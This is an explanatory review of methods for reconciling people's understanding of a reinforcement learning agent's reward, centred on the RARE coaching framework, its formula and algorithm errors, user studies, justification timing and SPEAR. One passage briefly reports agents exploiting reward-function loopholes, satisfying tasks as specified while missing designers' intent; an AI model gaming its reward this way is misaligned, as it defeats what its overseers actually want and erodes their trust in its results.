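# Augmenting and repairing rewards so that people can understand what a reinforcement learning agent is trying to do

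## Rewards, policies and the ways people misread an agent's goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the rule that produces it, the reward function, defines the agent's goal. People who supervise such agents, or work beside them, often have an incomplete or wrong idea of that rule. For example, someone who does not know that a warehouse robot loses points for crossing a busy aisle will find its detours baffling. Researchers have built several methods to correct this mismatch, some of which change the person's idea of the reward while others change the agent's reward.

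### The decision process

The standard description of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write it as five items:

M = (S, A, T, R, γ)

S is the set of states, or situations the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. R is the reward function, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

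The agent tries to make a sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 a distant reward counts as much as a near one. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) also give a mathematical reason for discounting, which is that if each reward is bounded, a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite even in a task that never ends.

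A policy, π(a | s), is the rule by which the agent picks an action: it gives the probability of action a in state s. To compare actions the agent uses Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and the next action, and E is the average over possible outcomes. An agent that has the right Q-values for the best policy can choose the action with the highest Q-value without further planning. But its choices are hard to explain from Q-values alone. Tabrez and Hayes, in *Improving Human-Robot Interaction through Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the updates merge all future outcomes into one expectation, so the separate risks and rewards behind a choice are lost.

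### Two corners of a grid

*Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019), which introduced the RARE framework (Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation), illustrates the problem with a grid that has a reward of +10 in the top left corner and +100 in the top right. Suppose the grid is six cells wide and a person starts in the second column of the second row. The person moves one cell at a time, the run ends at either corner, and γ is 0.9.

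The +10 is two steps away, so from the start it is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The +100 is five steps away and worth 0.9⁵ × 100, or about 59. (Crediting each reward to the move that enters its cell, rather than to the cell itself, gives 9 and about 66, so the +100 is still worth more.) Anyone who knows both rewards and can do the sum goes to the right-hand corner. If someone heads for the +10 instead, Tabrez and colleagues infer that the person is choosing sensibly from a faulty reward function and probably does not know about the +100.

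The Q-values of the first step show where the evidence comes from. Each is calculated by assuming that the person makes the best moves afterwards, according to the reward they know.

| First step | Q-value if the person knows both rewards | Q-value if the person knows only the +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 59.0 | 8.1 |
| Right | 59.0 | 6.6 |
| Left | 47.8 | 8.1 |

A step up lies on a shortest path to both corners, so an observer learns nothing from it. A step left is informative because a person who knows only the +10 sees it as a best move, while a person who knows both rewards sees it as losing about 11 points.

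Real people also make mistakes, and researchers commonly assume that they choose an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/σ), where σ sets how noisy the choices are. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that econometrics and machine learning arrived at this kind of formula from independent starting points. With σ at 5, a person who knew both rewards would still step left about once for every nine steps right. A whole walk to the wrong corner is therefore much better evidence of what the person believes than a single step.

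Even a person's whole walk does not rule out other explanations. Someone who knows about the +100 would still rationally prefer the +10 if they had a discount factor below about 0.46, thought the route to the right was probably blocked (with less than a 14 percent chance of getting through), or imagined an unavoidable penalty of 80 in the last cell before the prize. Rawat and Rust show that, without further assumptions, behaviour does not jointly determine the reward, the discount factor and the person's beliefs about transitions. RARE assumes that the person is wrong about the reward. Tabrez and colleagues themselves cite work by Reddy, Dragan and Levine that instead assumes the person is wrong about how actions change the world. The difference matters in practice because telling someone about the +100 does not help if they already know about it and believe there is a wall in the way.

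### Working back from behaviour to a reward

The general name for this kind of reasoning is inverse reinforcement learning: given what somebody did, find a reward function under which it makes sense. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000. Much of the work since then has used a linear reward, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) defines as

r(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

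Each φ is a feature, a measurable aspect of the state, and each w is a feature weight, the number that sets how much the feature counts. This form is old but still in use. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) use it to let non-experts turn a task's objectives into a few reward terms and then fit the weights to their preferences.

In the grid, the first feature is 1 in the left corner and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 1 in the right corner and 0 elsewhere. Their true weights are 10 and 100. A person who does not know about the larger reward acts as if the second weight were 0.

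Linearity makes the inference tractable because a path's value is the sum of its discounted feature counts, each multiplied by its weight. The walk to the left corner has counts of 0.81 and 0, and the walk to the right corner has counts of 0 and 0.59. A widely used algorithm, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, starts with a guess at the weights, computes the resulting policy, and compares its feature counts with those in the demonstrations. It then shifts each weight by a fraction of the difference and repeats until the counts agree. Suppose the guess is the true pair, 10 and 100, but the demonstrator keeps walking left. The resulting policy visits the left corner less often than the demonstrator does and the right corner more often, so the algorithm raises the first weight and lowers the second.

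It cannot find the one right answer. If the demonstrator always makes the best move, the walk to the left fits any positive first weight, as long as the second weight is less than about 1.37 times the first. For example, the weights could be 10 and 0, 10 and 13, or 1,000 and 1,000.

A deeper ambiguity remains even for an observer who sees the person's policy in every state and knows the transitions and the discount factor. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

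r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

The best policy stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the theorem that expert behaviour determines the reward except for such a state-dependent term, which it cannot determine. If h is the value of each cell under the best policy, the new reward is zero for every best move and negative for every other move (a first step to the left earns −11.2). The numbers 10 and 100 need not appear in this reward, yet an agent trained on it walks to the +100 just as an agent trained on the original does.

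Rawat and Rust note that rewards which lead to the same behaviour under one set of transitions can lead to different behaviour under another, so the choice between them might matter if somebody built a wall across the grid. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when the model leaves out part of the state, the inferred reward may reflect the traveller's beliefs and constraints as well as their goals. For example, if the wall had been there all along but only the person could see it, the observer would wrongly conclude that the person did not care for the +100.

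### Three rewards that can disagree

If a robot joins the person in the grid, there are up to three different reward functions. The true reward describes the task correctly: +10 on the left and +100 on the right. The believed reward is the one the person acts on, here only the +10. The learned reward is the one the robot infers from demonstrations, choices or corrections. A robot that learned only by watching this person would also underestimate the reward in the right-hand corner and walk to the +10.

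"Believed reward" must also cover what a person thinks the agent is trying to achieve, which may differ from what the person wants. *Explicable Policy Search* traces the human's expectation of an agent to the human's own reward and the human's belief about how the environment responds to actions. Either can differ from what the agent works with. A supervisor may know about both corners but assume that the robot's job is to fetch the +10, and so mistake its movement to the right for a malfunction.

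Who knows the true reward depends on the setting. RARE requires a robot that has a complete specification of it and a person who does not. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, start from the reverse case, known as value alignment, where only the human knows the true reward and the agent has to infer it. Sometimes the true reward is not written down at all. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats it as the designer's preferences over outcomes, which the agent never sees, so the agent optimises a proxy that approximates them. A reward written by an engineer can be wrong in the same way as one inferred by a machine.

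### Why printing the reward does not settle it

Simply showing people an agent's reward function may not correct their misunderstanding of it. Sanneman and Shah note that a person may be unable to keep many features in mind at once, and that the features may mean nothing to a human reader, as happens when a neural network has formed them. Working rewards can also be enormous. Rawat and Rust report that the route-preference function estimated from Google Maps trips has 360 million parameters. The corner example shows that the goal can be hard to see even in a short, legible reward. Quite different functions can produce the same behaviour, so a reader given the version made of zeros and penalties would understand the function correctly and completely but might never discover that it is all about one corner.

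Sanneman and Shah observe that people who understand every feature and every weight may still fail to turn them into a plan. In the grid, with +10 on the left and +100 on the right, the agent goes right at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.4 the left corner is worth 1.6 and the right about 1.0, so the agent goes left, although the reward hasn't changed. Experts also misjudge how a reward will translate into actions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which agents satisfied the task as their designers had defined it but missed what the designers intended, even though the designers had full access to the reward function. It also reports that most experienced developers now expect a reward function to contain exploitable loopholes.

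One partial remedy is to split the reward into named parts and show how much each contributes to a Q-value. This helps explain why the agent made a particular choice, but not which of the three rewards should change.

### Four repairs and two ambiguous words

When the agent has the right reward but a person misunderstands it, the direct repair is to tell the person what it is, for example that there is a +100 in the top right corner. This changes only the reward the person believes the agent has. If the agent behaves well but its reward function is unreadable, a designer can replace the function with a simpler one that still produces the same policy, such as a single number in one corner instead of a table of zeros and penalties.

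A designer can also change the agent's behaviour to match people's expectations. Sometimes this loses no reward. Five shortest paths lead from the start to the +100, all worth 59, so the robot can take the one an onlooker expects. But if the onlooker expects it to go to the +10, matching that expectation loses about 51 points a run. If the agent's learned reward is wrong, somebody has to find the missing or mistaken component and correct it. Using the wrong repair can do harm, because a robot that has learned the wrong reward and explains it to people will pass the mistake on to them.

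"Explicable" has two meanings in this literature. It most often describes behaviour. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, measure it by the distance between the agent's plan and the plan an observer expects. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) turns this into a score that falls as the distance to the nearest expected plan grows, and it mostly leaves the exact function open. In reward design, an explicable reward is sparse, with non-zero values in only a few places, and informative, so that an agent learns quickly from it. Explicable rewards and explicable behaviour don't imply each other, so an agent may learn quickly from a sparse reward and still behave in ways observers don't expect.

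"Augmentation" means adding a component to a reward function, but papers differ on whose reward function they augment. RARE augments a human teammate's by explaining the component to them. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (2021) uses the word in the same sense for its method, SPEAR (Single-shot Policy Explanation for Augmenting Rewards). Other work adds to the agent's own reward. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), a language model writes an additional reward function that steers the agent towards a user's preferences and lists each component by name. Rawat and Rust describe a bonus for randomness in the agent's choices, which keeps it exploring and is not meant for a human audience. An engineer can change an agent's reward in code and know that the change has taken effect, whereas a robot augmenting a teammate's reward must first work out which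 component the teammate lacks and then rely on words to convey it.

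## Finding and correcting what a teammate does not know about the reward

When Tabrez and colleagues published RARE, most research on human-robot teamwork was about robots adapting to people. In RARE, the robot coaches its human teammate and changes only what that person believes the reward to be. During the task, the robot has to estimate what the person knows, decide whether interrupting is worthwhile, and choose what to say.

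### A model for every state of knowledge

RARE splits the true reward into components and gives each one a variable, which Tabrez and colleagues call a comprehension feature. The feature is 1 if the person knows about the component and 0 if not. The grid with the +10 and the +100 has two of these features, so there are four possible states of knowledge: the person knows about both rewards, only the +10, only the +100, or neither.

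The robot adds these variables to its description of the world. Two people standing in the same cell are in different states if only one of them knows about the +100. The robot can see which cell a person is in, but it has to infer what that person knows.

To connect knowledge with behaviour, the robot trains a policy for each candidate believed reward and builds a hidden Markov model around it. A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities, while an observer sees only the signals those states give off. In RARE, the signals are the visible effects of the person's latest action. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ comes from the policy π and the transition rule T:

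A(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a)

The probability that the person moves to s′ is the chance that they pick an action multiplied by the chance that it leads to s′, added up over all possible actions. Each model then gives a likelihood for the path the person took, which is the probability that someone with that believed reward would have taken it.

If the policy always makes the best move, any path with a mistake has a likelihood of zero. The models therefore need some noise, and the exp(Q/σ) rule for imperfect choices is one way to add it.

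### A formula that throws evidence away

The robot next has to turn the likelihoods into a degree of confidence in each candidate. Tabrez and colleagues propose a softmax, a formula that exponentiates a set of scores and divides each result by the total. With τ for the observed path and oᵢ for the i-th candidate model, it reads

P(oᵢ | s) = exp(P(τ | oᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(P(τ | oⱼ))

The result is not proportional to the likelihood, although they describe it that way. Suppose one candidate gives the path a likelihood of 0.01 and another gives it 0.0001. Dividing each likelihood by their sum gives 0.99 and 0.01, but the printed formula gives 0.502 and 0.498, because exp(0.01) and exp(0.0001) are very close to 1. A likelihood can't exceed 1, so even if one candidate predicts the path perfectly and the other rules it out, the first gets only 0.73. With eight candidates, the maximum is 0.28.

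Watching the person for longer can make the estimate of what they know worse. A path's likelihood is a product of step probabilities, so it shrinks as the path grows, and the printed formula moves towards giving every candidate equal probability. The grid shows this after two steps if it is two rows deep, σ is again 5 and the four states of knowledge are equally likely at the start. From the same starting cell as before, the person steps left and then up into the +10 corner.

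| What the robot has seen | Chance that the person does not know about the +100, dividing likelihoods by their sum | The same chance under the printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A step left | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| A step left, then a step up into the corner | 0.99998 | 0.55 |

The second step is nearly conclusive evidence that the teammate doesn't know about the +100, since almost nobody who knew would end the run for a tenth of that reward. But the printed formula makes the robot slightly less sure of this. Using log-likelihoods inside the exponentials fixes the problem, because exp(log L) is L and the formula then reduces to dividing by the sum. Tabrez and colleagues may well have intended this.

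Oddly, s is also missing from the right-hand side. An observation should change a robot's beliefs only if it is more probable in some states than in others, so the robot learns nothing from an observation whose probability does not depend on the state. According to the paper's text, the function should link each candidate model to the matching comprehension features. The formula makes more sense as the robot's confidence in each candidate than as the probability of an observation.

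### Whether to speak

The robot decides what to do by solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the whole state and has to act on probabilities. It can take physical actions, such as placing a block, or what Tabrez and colleagues call social actions, such as telling the person about a reward component. In the model, speaking switches one comprehension feature from 0 to 1, which changes how the person behaves from then on but doesn't directly advance the task. The robot should speak when the expected improvement outweighs the disruption of interrupting.

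For the person who has just stepped left, the +10 is one step away and worth 9, and the +100 is six steps away and worth about 53. Telling them about the +100 gains about 44 points if they were heading for the +10, and nothing if they already knew about the +100. If the robot assumes that anyone unaware of the +100 is heading for the +10, the expected gain is about 39 points when it is 0.87 confident that the person is unaware, and about 25 points when it is 0.57 confident. If an interruption loses 30 points' worth of time, a robot that divides likelihoods by their sum will speak up, and one that uses the printed formula will stay silent while its teammate walks to the +10.

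The model also assumes that a person learns whatever the robot tells them, because the comprehension feature changes as soon as the robot speaks. But a person may mishear the robot or not believe it, and both happened when Tabrez and colleagues tried RARE on people.

### Choosing the correction

The paper's Algorithm 1 chooses which component to explain. It handles only rewards and penalties that arrive at the end of a task, and it works as follows:

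1. Simulate the policy that the person would follow under their believed reward until the task ends. Add up the true reward collected on the way and record the final state.
2. Take one component that the person lacks, add it to the believed reward, and simulate the policy trained on this enlarged reward from the same starting point. Again add up the true reward. Do this for each missing component in turn.
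3. Keep the component whose policy collected the most, provided that it beats the person's current plan.
4. Put the person's action, the final state and the missing component into a sentence template.

The algorithm simulates each run using the reward the person believes in, then scores it with the true reward. In the grid, without discounting, the person's current policy collects 10 and the policy with the extra component collects 100, so the robot explains the +100.

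The template tells the person that if they take a certain action, they will fail the task in a certain state because of a certain component. A designer has to supply the phrases for the action, state and component. This wording suits a hidden penalty better than a missed reward. For the grid, *An Explainable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Enabling Robots to Coach Humans*, by Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, suggests telling the person that they won't get the best reward and adding "There's a better reward in the top right corner." Advice without a reason would be just "That's a bad move".

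Line 24 of the algorithm, which should carry out the third step, appears to contain a mistake. It compares the latest total, r_c, with the best total so far, r_π, and then reads

if r_c > r_π then r_c ← r_π

This overwrites the new total with the old one. As printed, the algorithm never raises the record above the total of the person's current plan, so it keeps the last component that improves on that plan. If it tried a component worth 50 extra points and then one worth 5, it would explain the one worth 5. Swapping the two sides of the assignment makes the record rise whenever a candidate beats it, as the paper describes.

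Even the corrected version can miss useful corrections, because it adds only one component at a time. For example, a person may be about to walk into a hazard they don't know about. The shortest detour passes through a second hazard, equally bad and also unknown to them, while a longer route is safe. Telling them only about the first hazard sends them into the second, and telling them only about the second doesn't change their path. Neither correction alone improves the score, so the algorithm recommends nothing, although both together would lead them to take the safe route.

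In *Mediating Trust and Influence in Human-Robot Interaction via Explainable AI*, Tabrez and Hayes criticize RARE for correcting one mistake at a time, which is slow and tedious for the person. They also object that it ignores what the listener knows about the surroundings. In a burning building, it might tell a first-time visitor that there is a fire near Conference Room 3. The visitor may not know where that is, but would know what to do if told that the north half of the building is on fire.

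### How quickly the candidates multiply

The teammate either knows or doesn't know each component of the reward, so with n components there are 2ⁿ rewards the teammate might believe in. Each of these rewards needs its own trained policy and hidden Markov model. The times below assume one minute of training per policy.

| Reward components | Candidate believed rewards | Training time |
|---|---|---|
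| 2 | 4 | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 8 | 8 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 years |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 2,000 years |

Algorithm 1 needs little computation by comparison, because it simulates only the person's current policy and at most one more for each missing component. Most of the computation goes into training all the policies beforehand and solving the POMDP, which contains 2ⁿ copies of every state of the world.

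Tabrez and colleagues acknowledge that RARE easily becomes intractable when the reward is not trivial. They suggest assuming that the teammate already knows some components of the reward. If people are assumed to know 15 of 20 components, only 32 candidates remain, but the robot can then never discover that someone is missing one of the 15. They also suggest merging similar states and using a simpler approximation of the reward, and Tabrez and Hayes planned to look for states to merge by analysing the decision process as a graph. To address this problem, the group later developed SPEAR, which uses integer programming to compose a single short message.

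### A puzzle with a robot arm

Tabrez and colleagues tested RARE with 26 people, each of whom played a colour version of Sudoku with Sawyer, a manufacturing robot from Rethink Robotics. The board had six rows of six cells, and the blocks came in six colours. No row could contain the same colour twice, and no block could touch another of the same colour, even diagonally. The person and the robot worked at the same time, each filling the three rows nearest to them, starting from their own edge. When they met in the middle, earlier choices could leave a cell with no legal colour. Blocks stayed where the players put them.

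The robot had trained on every solution of the board and could tell when a move would make the puzzle impossible. Before placing a block, participants had to put it in a staging area and solve a multiplication problem, which gave the robot time to interrupt. In the control condition, the robot warned only that the move would lead to failure, while in the justification condition it also explained which rule the person would end up breaking. People who made no such mistake heard no warning and formed a third group.

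Eight of the ten games in which the robot gave a warning but no reason ended in failure, compared with two of the ten in which it gave a reason. People in the control condition often thought their move looked fine and didn't trust a robot that didn't explain its warnings. One complained that "it did not give details regarding the wrong step". Of the two who failed despite hearing reasons, one was too absorbed in the game to take in what the robot said, and the other forgot that the game was collaborative and started treating the robot as a rival.

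The paper gives no significance test for this difference. A two-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.023, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 2.3% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence for a study of 20 people, but Tabrez and colleagues had not planned the comparison. They had expected the bare warning to lead to longer games, not to lost ones. Researchers who look at several outcomes will sometimes find a striking result by chance, so the study needs repeating with failure as the planned measure.

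The planned measures were ratings that participants gave afterwards on seven-point scales. Tabrez and colleagues compared the ratings with an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether the averages of several groups differ more than expected from the spread within the groups.

| Rating | Difference among the three groups | Reason against bare warning | Reason against no interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
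| Helpfulness | F(2, 23) = 7.23, p < 0.004 | p < 0.009 | p = 0.013 |
| Intelligence | F(2, 23) = 6.99, p < 0.005 | p = 0.225 | p = 0.003 |
| Sociability | p = 0.1 | not significant overall | not significant overall |

Participants found the robot that gave reasons more helpful than the one that only warned, but not reliably more intelligent. They rated it more intelligent than the no-interruption group rated theirs, but that comparison is hard to interpret because those six people ended up in the group by playing well and never heard the robot's advice. Tabrez (2023) writes in *Effective Human-Machine Teaming through Communicative Autonomous Agents that Explain, Coach, and Convince* that participants found the robot more intelligent when it gave justifications, but the evidence for this is weak when the comparison is with a robot that only warned.

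Participants also rated the robot after the game, when most of the control group had just lost. Losing alone could have made the robot seem less helpful. The sample was narrow. Participants were between 18 and 30, all came from science and engineering backgrounds, and on average they rated their familiarity with robots at about 5 out of 7.

The experiment's most serious limitation is that it hardly tests RARE's central idea. The reward had just three classes of component (the row rule, the rule about neighbours, and victory), and the experimenters had explained the rules and used small test puzzles to check that participants understood them. The participants therefore presumably knew about the components but lacked the foresight to see where a legal-looking move would lead. One of them wrote afterwards, "I learnt to think of moves ahead". The study is good evidence that people are more likely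 to heed an expert robot if it gives a reason, but it does not show that the robot can discover what somebody doesn't know about the reward. The paper never compares the robot's estimates with the participants' actual knowledge. Sanneman and Shah later proposed a set of tests for measuring how well people understand a reward.

### What RARE takes for granted

RARE requires the robot to know the full true reward. That is easy in Sudoku, because the rules are complete and a computer can check every solution. In a warehouse or a search operation, nobody can be sure that the reward includes everything that matters. If the robot's reward lacks a component that the person knows about, the robot will treat the person's sensible behaviour as an error and try to correct it. The Sudoku result makes this more worrying, because people are more inclined to follow the robot's suggestion when they hear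 a reason for it. Tabrez and colleagues leave for future work the case where two agents each know part of the reward and could learn from each other.

RARE also assumes that the person plans well and attributes every bad move to a faulty reward. This assumption can fail for the Sudoku players, who may know all the rules and still not see six moves ahead. Telling such a player which rule they are about to break may still help, because it directs their attention to the right part of the board. But a robot that records this as a lesson learned will overestimate the player. It will treat that rule as known from then on and be unable to explain why the player makes the same mistake again.

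A third assumption, which Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes state explicitly, is that a person may take the reward in some state to be zero when it is not, but never holds a wrong non-zero value. They restrict the problem this way to make it tractable, but the restriction excludes many ordinary errors. For example, someone might think the left corner of the grid holds 200 points. From the starting position, that corner would be worth 0.81 × 200 = 162 to them, so hearing about the +100, worth 59, would not change their mind. None of RARE's four candidates matches this person's beliefs. The robot would conclude that they did not know about the +100 and tell them, but they would still go left.

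If the model also covered mistaken values, the number of candidates would grow even faster. With each component known, unknown or mistaken, ten components would give 59,049 candidates instead of 1,024, and the robot would still have to work out what the mistaken value was. RARE would also need a different kind of sentence, because Algorithm 1 can only add to a person's believed reward, and "there is no prize there" removes something from it.

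### Advice that changes without warning

RARE explains to people a component of the reward that was present from the start. The Colorado group's later experiments used tasks in which the facts change. A drone learns something new and changes its advice, but its human teammate is still working from the old facts and can't see why.

In *Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness*, Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2022) had 19 people wearing augmented-reality headsets search a floor grid for virtual mines while a simulated drone scouted ahead with an unreliable sensor. The drone showed them arrows to follow in one round, a heat map of where the mines probably were in another, and both in a third. Participants ranked the combination as more trustworthy than the arrows alone, and they finished faster with it than with the heat map alone (237 seconds on average,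 against 297). Practice may explain some of the speed, since everyone did the combined round last.

Participants were annoyed when an arrow suddenly reversed. The drone was only responding to a new reading, but they thought it was indecisive and wanted to know why it had changed. Tabrez also reports that some participants assumed by default that the drone's suggestions were right, while others kept ignoring good ones. Constant explanations would not obviously help either group, because people stop paying attention to messages that arrive all the time.

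Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, therefore looked for a rule about when to explain. They use "justification" for an explanation that comes when the person's expectations and the robot's advice have diverged, and that aims to convince. Their rule measures the divergence in two ways. The first is a difference in expected reward:

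D = | reward the robot expects if the person follows its advice − reward the person expects from their own plan |

The second compares the two routes. It takes every cell that lies on one route but not on the other and adds up

T = Σ δ^d

where d is the cell's distance from the person and δ is a number below 1, so nearby differences count for more. With δ at 0.9, three differing cells at distances of 1, 2 and 3 give a T of 2.44, while three at distances of 10, 11 and 12 give 0.94. T matters because a new route can be confusing even when it is worth exactly as much as the old one.

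The value of a justification is then the largest of three quantities, where a, b, c and e are weights:

V = max(aD, bT, cD + eT)

The robot explains itself when V exceeds the cost of interrupting. This is the same trade-off as in RARE's POMDP, simplified so that a robot can compute it at every turn. However, a designer has to tune the four weights, the discount δ and the cost by hand for each task.

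The new method also estimates the person's beliefs differently. RARE compares the person's behaviour with up to 2ⁿ candidate rewards, whereas Luebbers and colleagues avoid this combinatorial explosion by assuming that the person still believes whatever the robot last told them. This works in their search task because the robots are the person's only source of information about the reward. It would work badly if the person had misread the last message or never accepted it. RARE could in principle detect both problems because it infers beliefs from behaviour.

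To test the timing, Luebbers and colleagues showed ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction recordings of a 21-turn treasure hunt. The students rated from 1 to 5 how useful a justification would be at the points where one could appear. Justifying at every turn scored 2.34 on average, and justifying every fourth turn, five times in all, scored 2.74. The new rule also produced five justifications but scored 4.16, so its advantage over the fixed schedule came from choosing better moments. Luebbers and Hayes (2024), in *Explainable Guidance and Justification for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, call its rating significantly higher, but the original paper gives only means and standard deviations. The ten viewers were also experts who watched the game and had no personal stake in it.

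### The reasons people follow and the reasons they trust

The same 2023 paper includes a larger experiment on what a justification should contain. Participants recruited online searched an 18-by-27-cell maze for 25 buried treasures, with 60 turns per round and advice from a team of drones. The timing rule determined when to justify a change of route, and what participants saw depended on their group.

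Some participants saw what Luebbers and colleagues call policy-based justifications, which compare results, for example by stating how many treasures the new path would yield on average compared with the old one. Others saw environment-based justifications, which show the evidence on a map that alternated between the old and new probabilities of finding treasure. Each kind had one version about the whole game and another about the next goal. A control group received advice without justifications. The analysis covered gameplay from 91 people and questionnaires from 80.

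| Average | Policy-based | Environment-based | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| The same, on turns when a justification was due | 55.5% | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Seconds per move | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |
| Clarity and usefulness of the justification (1 to 7) | 4.28 | 5.20 | not asked |

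People who saw policy-based justifications followed the advice more often than either of the other groups and found more treasure. But they trusted the system less than those who saw the maps, and found the justifications less informative. The Sudoku study showed no sign of this split between behaviour and opinion, perhaps because its explanations combined a predicted result (you will fail) with a cause (this rule).

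Two of the comparisons with the control group are weaker than the averages suggest. On the turns when a justification was due, policy-based justifications did reliably better than maps, but their lead over no justification (55.5 percent against 48.5) was not statistically significant. Neither kind produced reliably more trust than giving no justification. People in the Sudoku study wrote that they could not trust a robot that gave no reasons, whereas treasure hunters who got no reasons trusted their drones about as much as those who did. The difference may come from the tasks, since the Sudoku robot told people that a move that looked right to them was wrong, while the drones offered directions to people who had little other information.

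The extra obedience helped because the drones gave good advice. Across all participants, the share of moves that followed the advice correlated strongly with the number of treasures found (r = 0.77). Luebbers and colleagues recommend policy-based justifications when the robot is more competent than the person or when time is short, and environment-based ones when the person knows better or the robot is unreliable. Their experiment supports the first recommendation. The second is a prediction, since no participant had bad drones, but it is reasonable because people used to acting on a one-line comparison would probably have followed bad advice too.

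In *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, Luebbers (2024) turns the recommendation into a general aim. A robot should choose explanations that lead people to accept its guidance with little effort when its confidence is high, and to think harder when its confidence is low. The 2023 paper sketches an augmented-reality interface that switches between the two kinds of justification accordingly. Such a system depends on the robot's confidence being well founded, because a robot that is confident but wrong will pick the explanation that discourages people from checking.

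How people respond to a robot's advice also depends on what they have seen it do before. *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, by Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, describes how a failure weighs disproportionately on people's view of a robot when it is the last thing they saw. Neither RARE nor the timing rule tracks this, although a warning might need more support just after the robot makes a mistake. *When Robots Say No* suggests that the effect of an explanation may take time to appear. In its experiment, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined a request for immediate help. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained why, but it then recovered better among players who heard an explanation.

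## Describing where the reward is bad in a few words

RARE explains one reward component at a time, using phrases that a designer wrote in advance. In a burning building, however, the robot has to warn visitors about scattered dangerous places that nobody has named. It could list their coordinates, but a visitor looking for the exit can't use those. The robot needs familiar words that describe roughly the right places.

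### The smallest exact formula

Hayes and Shah (2017) had already worked on a version of this problem in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*. They wanted robots to describe their own policies and answer co-workers' questions, because even people who can inspect a robot's control code may not find the part that matters to them. To answer a question such as "When do you stop?", a robot must describe the set of states in which it stops.

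Hayes and Shah built these descriptions from predicates. A predicate is a yes-or-no test on a state with a phrase attached, such as "in the central hallway". The aim is to find the shortest logical formula that is true of every target state and of no other. Suppose a robot stops in the hallway when somebody is nearby, and also when nobody is. The two descriptions differ only in whether somebody is nearby, so that predicate can be dropped and they merge into "in the hallway". Hayes and Shah used the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a technique from the 1950s that repeats such mergers until none is left, then looks for the fewest merged terms that together cover all the target states. This last step is a set cover problem, in which the task is to choose the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list.

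The computation grows exponentially with the number of predicates, because each extra predicate doubles the number of yes-or-no combinations, just as each extra component doubles RARE's candidates. The merged terms can outnumber these combinations, and may exceed 534 trillion with 32 predicates. The formula must also be exact, so the robot can't describe the burning cells unless some combination of the available phrases picks out precisely those cells.

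### From a bad plan to a list of states

SPEAR, which the Colorado group introduced in 2021, accepts approximate descriptions. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2025), in *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching*, give the fullest account of it. Like RARE, it changes the person's believed reward and leaves the true reward alone:

R_updated(s) = R_initial(s) + U(s)

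R_initial is the reward the person believes in before the robot speaks, and U is the correction the robot conveys in words for each state s. The correction succeeds if the person collects enough of the true reward when planning with the updated reward.

The robot starts with an estimate of the believed reward. RARE gets this estimate by comparing many candidates, while SPEAR adjusts a single estimate based on what the person has done and what the robot has already told them. The robot then trains a policy on the estimate and simulates where the person would go, which is called a rollout. If actions have uncertain results, it runs several rollouts. It keeps a running total of the true reward during each rollout, and when the total falls below a threshold, it adds the state responsible to a list of places to mention.

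In the group's evacuation tests, reaching an exit earned 100 points, entering a fire lost 100 and each step lost 1. With a threshold of −50, a person who walks into a fire on the third step totals −103, so the burning cell goes on the list. Someone who takes 30 safe steps to an exit never falls below −30, so the robot says nothing about their detour. The designer decides what counts as a failure by choosing the threshold. At −20, the safe 30-step walk would also count as a failure.

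SPEAR, like RARE, assumes that people plan well and go wrong only because of a faulty reward. It also requires the listener to understand the predicates, and it assumes that the environment responds to actions in the same way throughout the time the person carries out the new plan.

### Choosing the cheapest words

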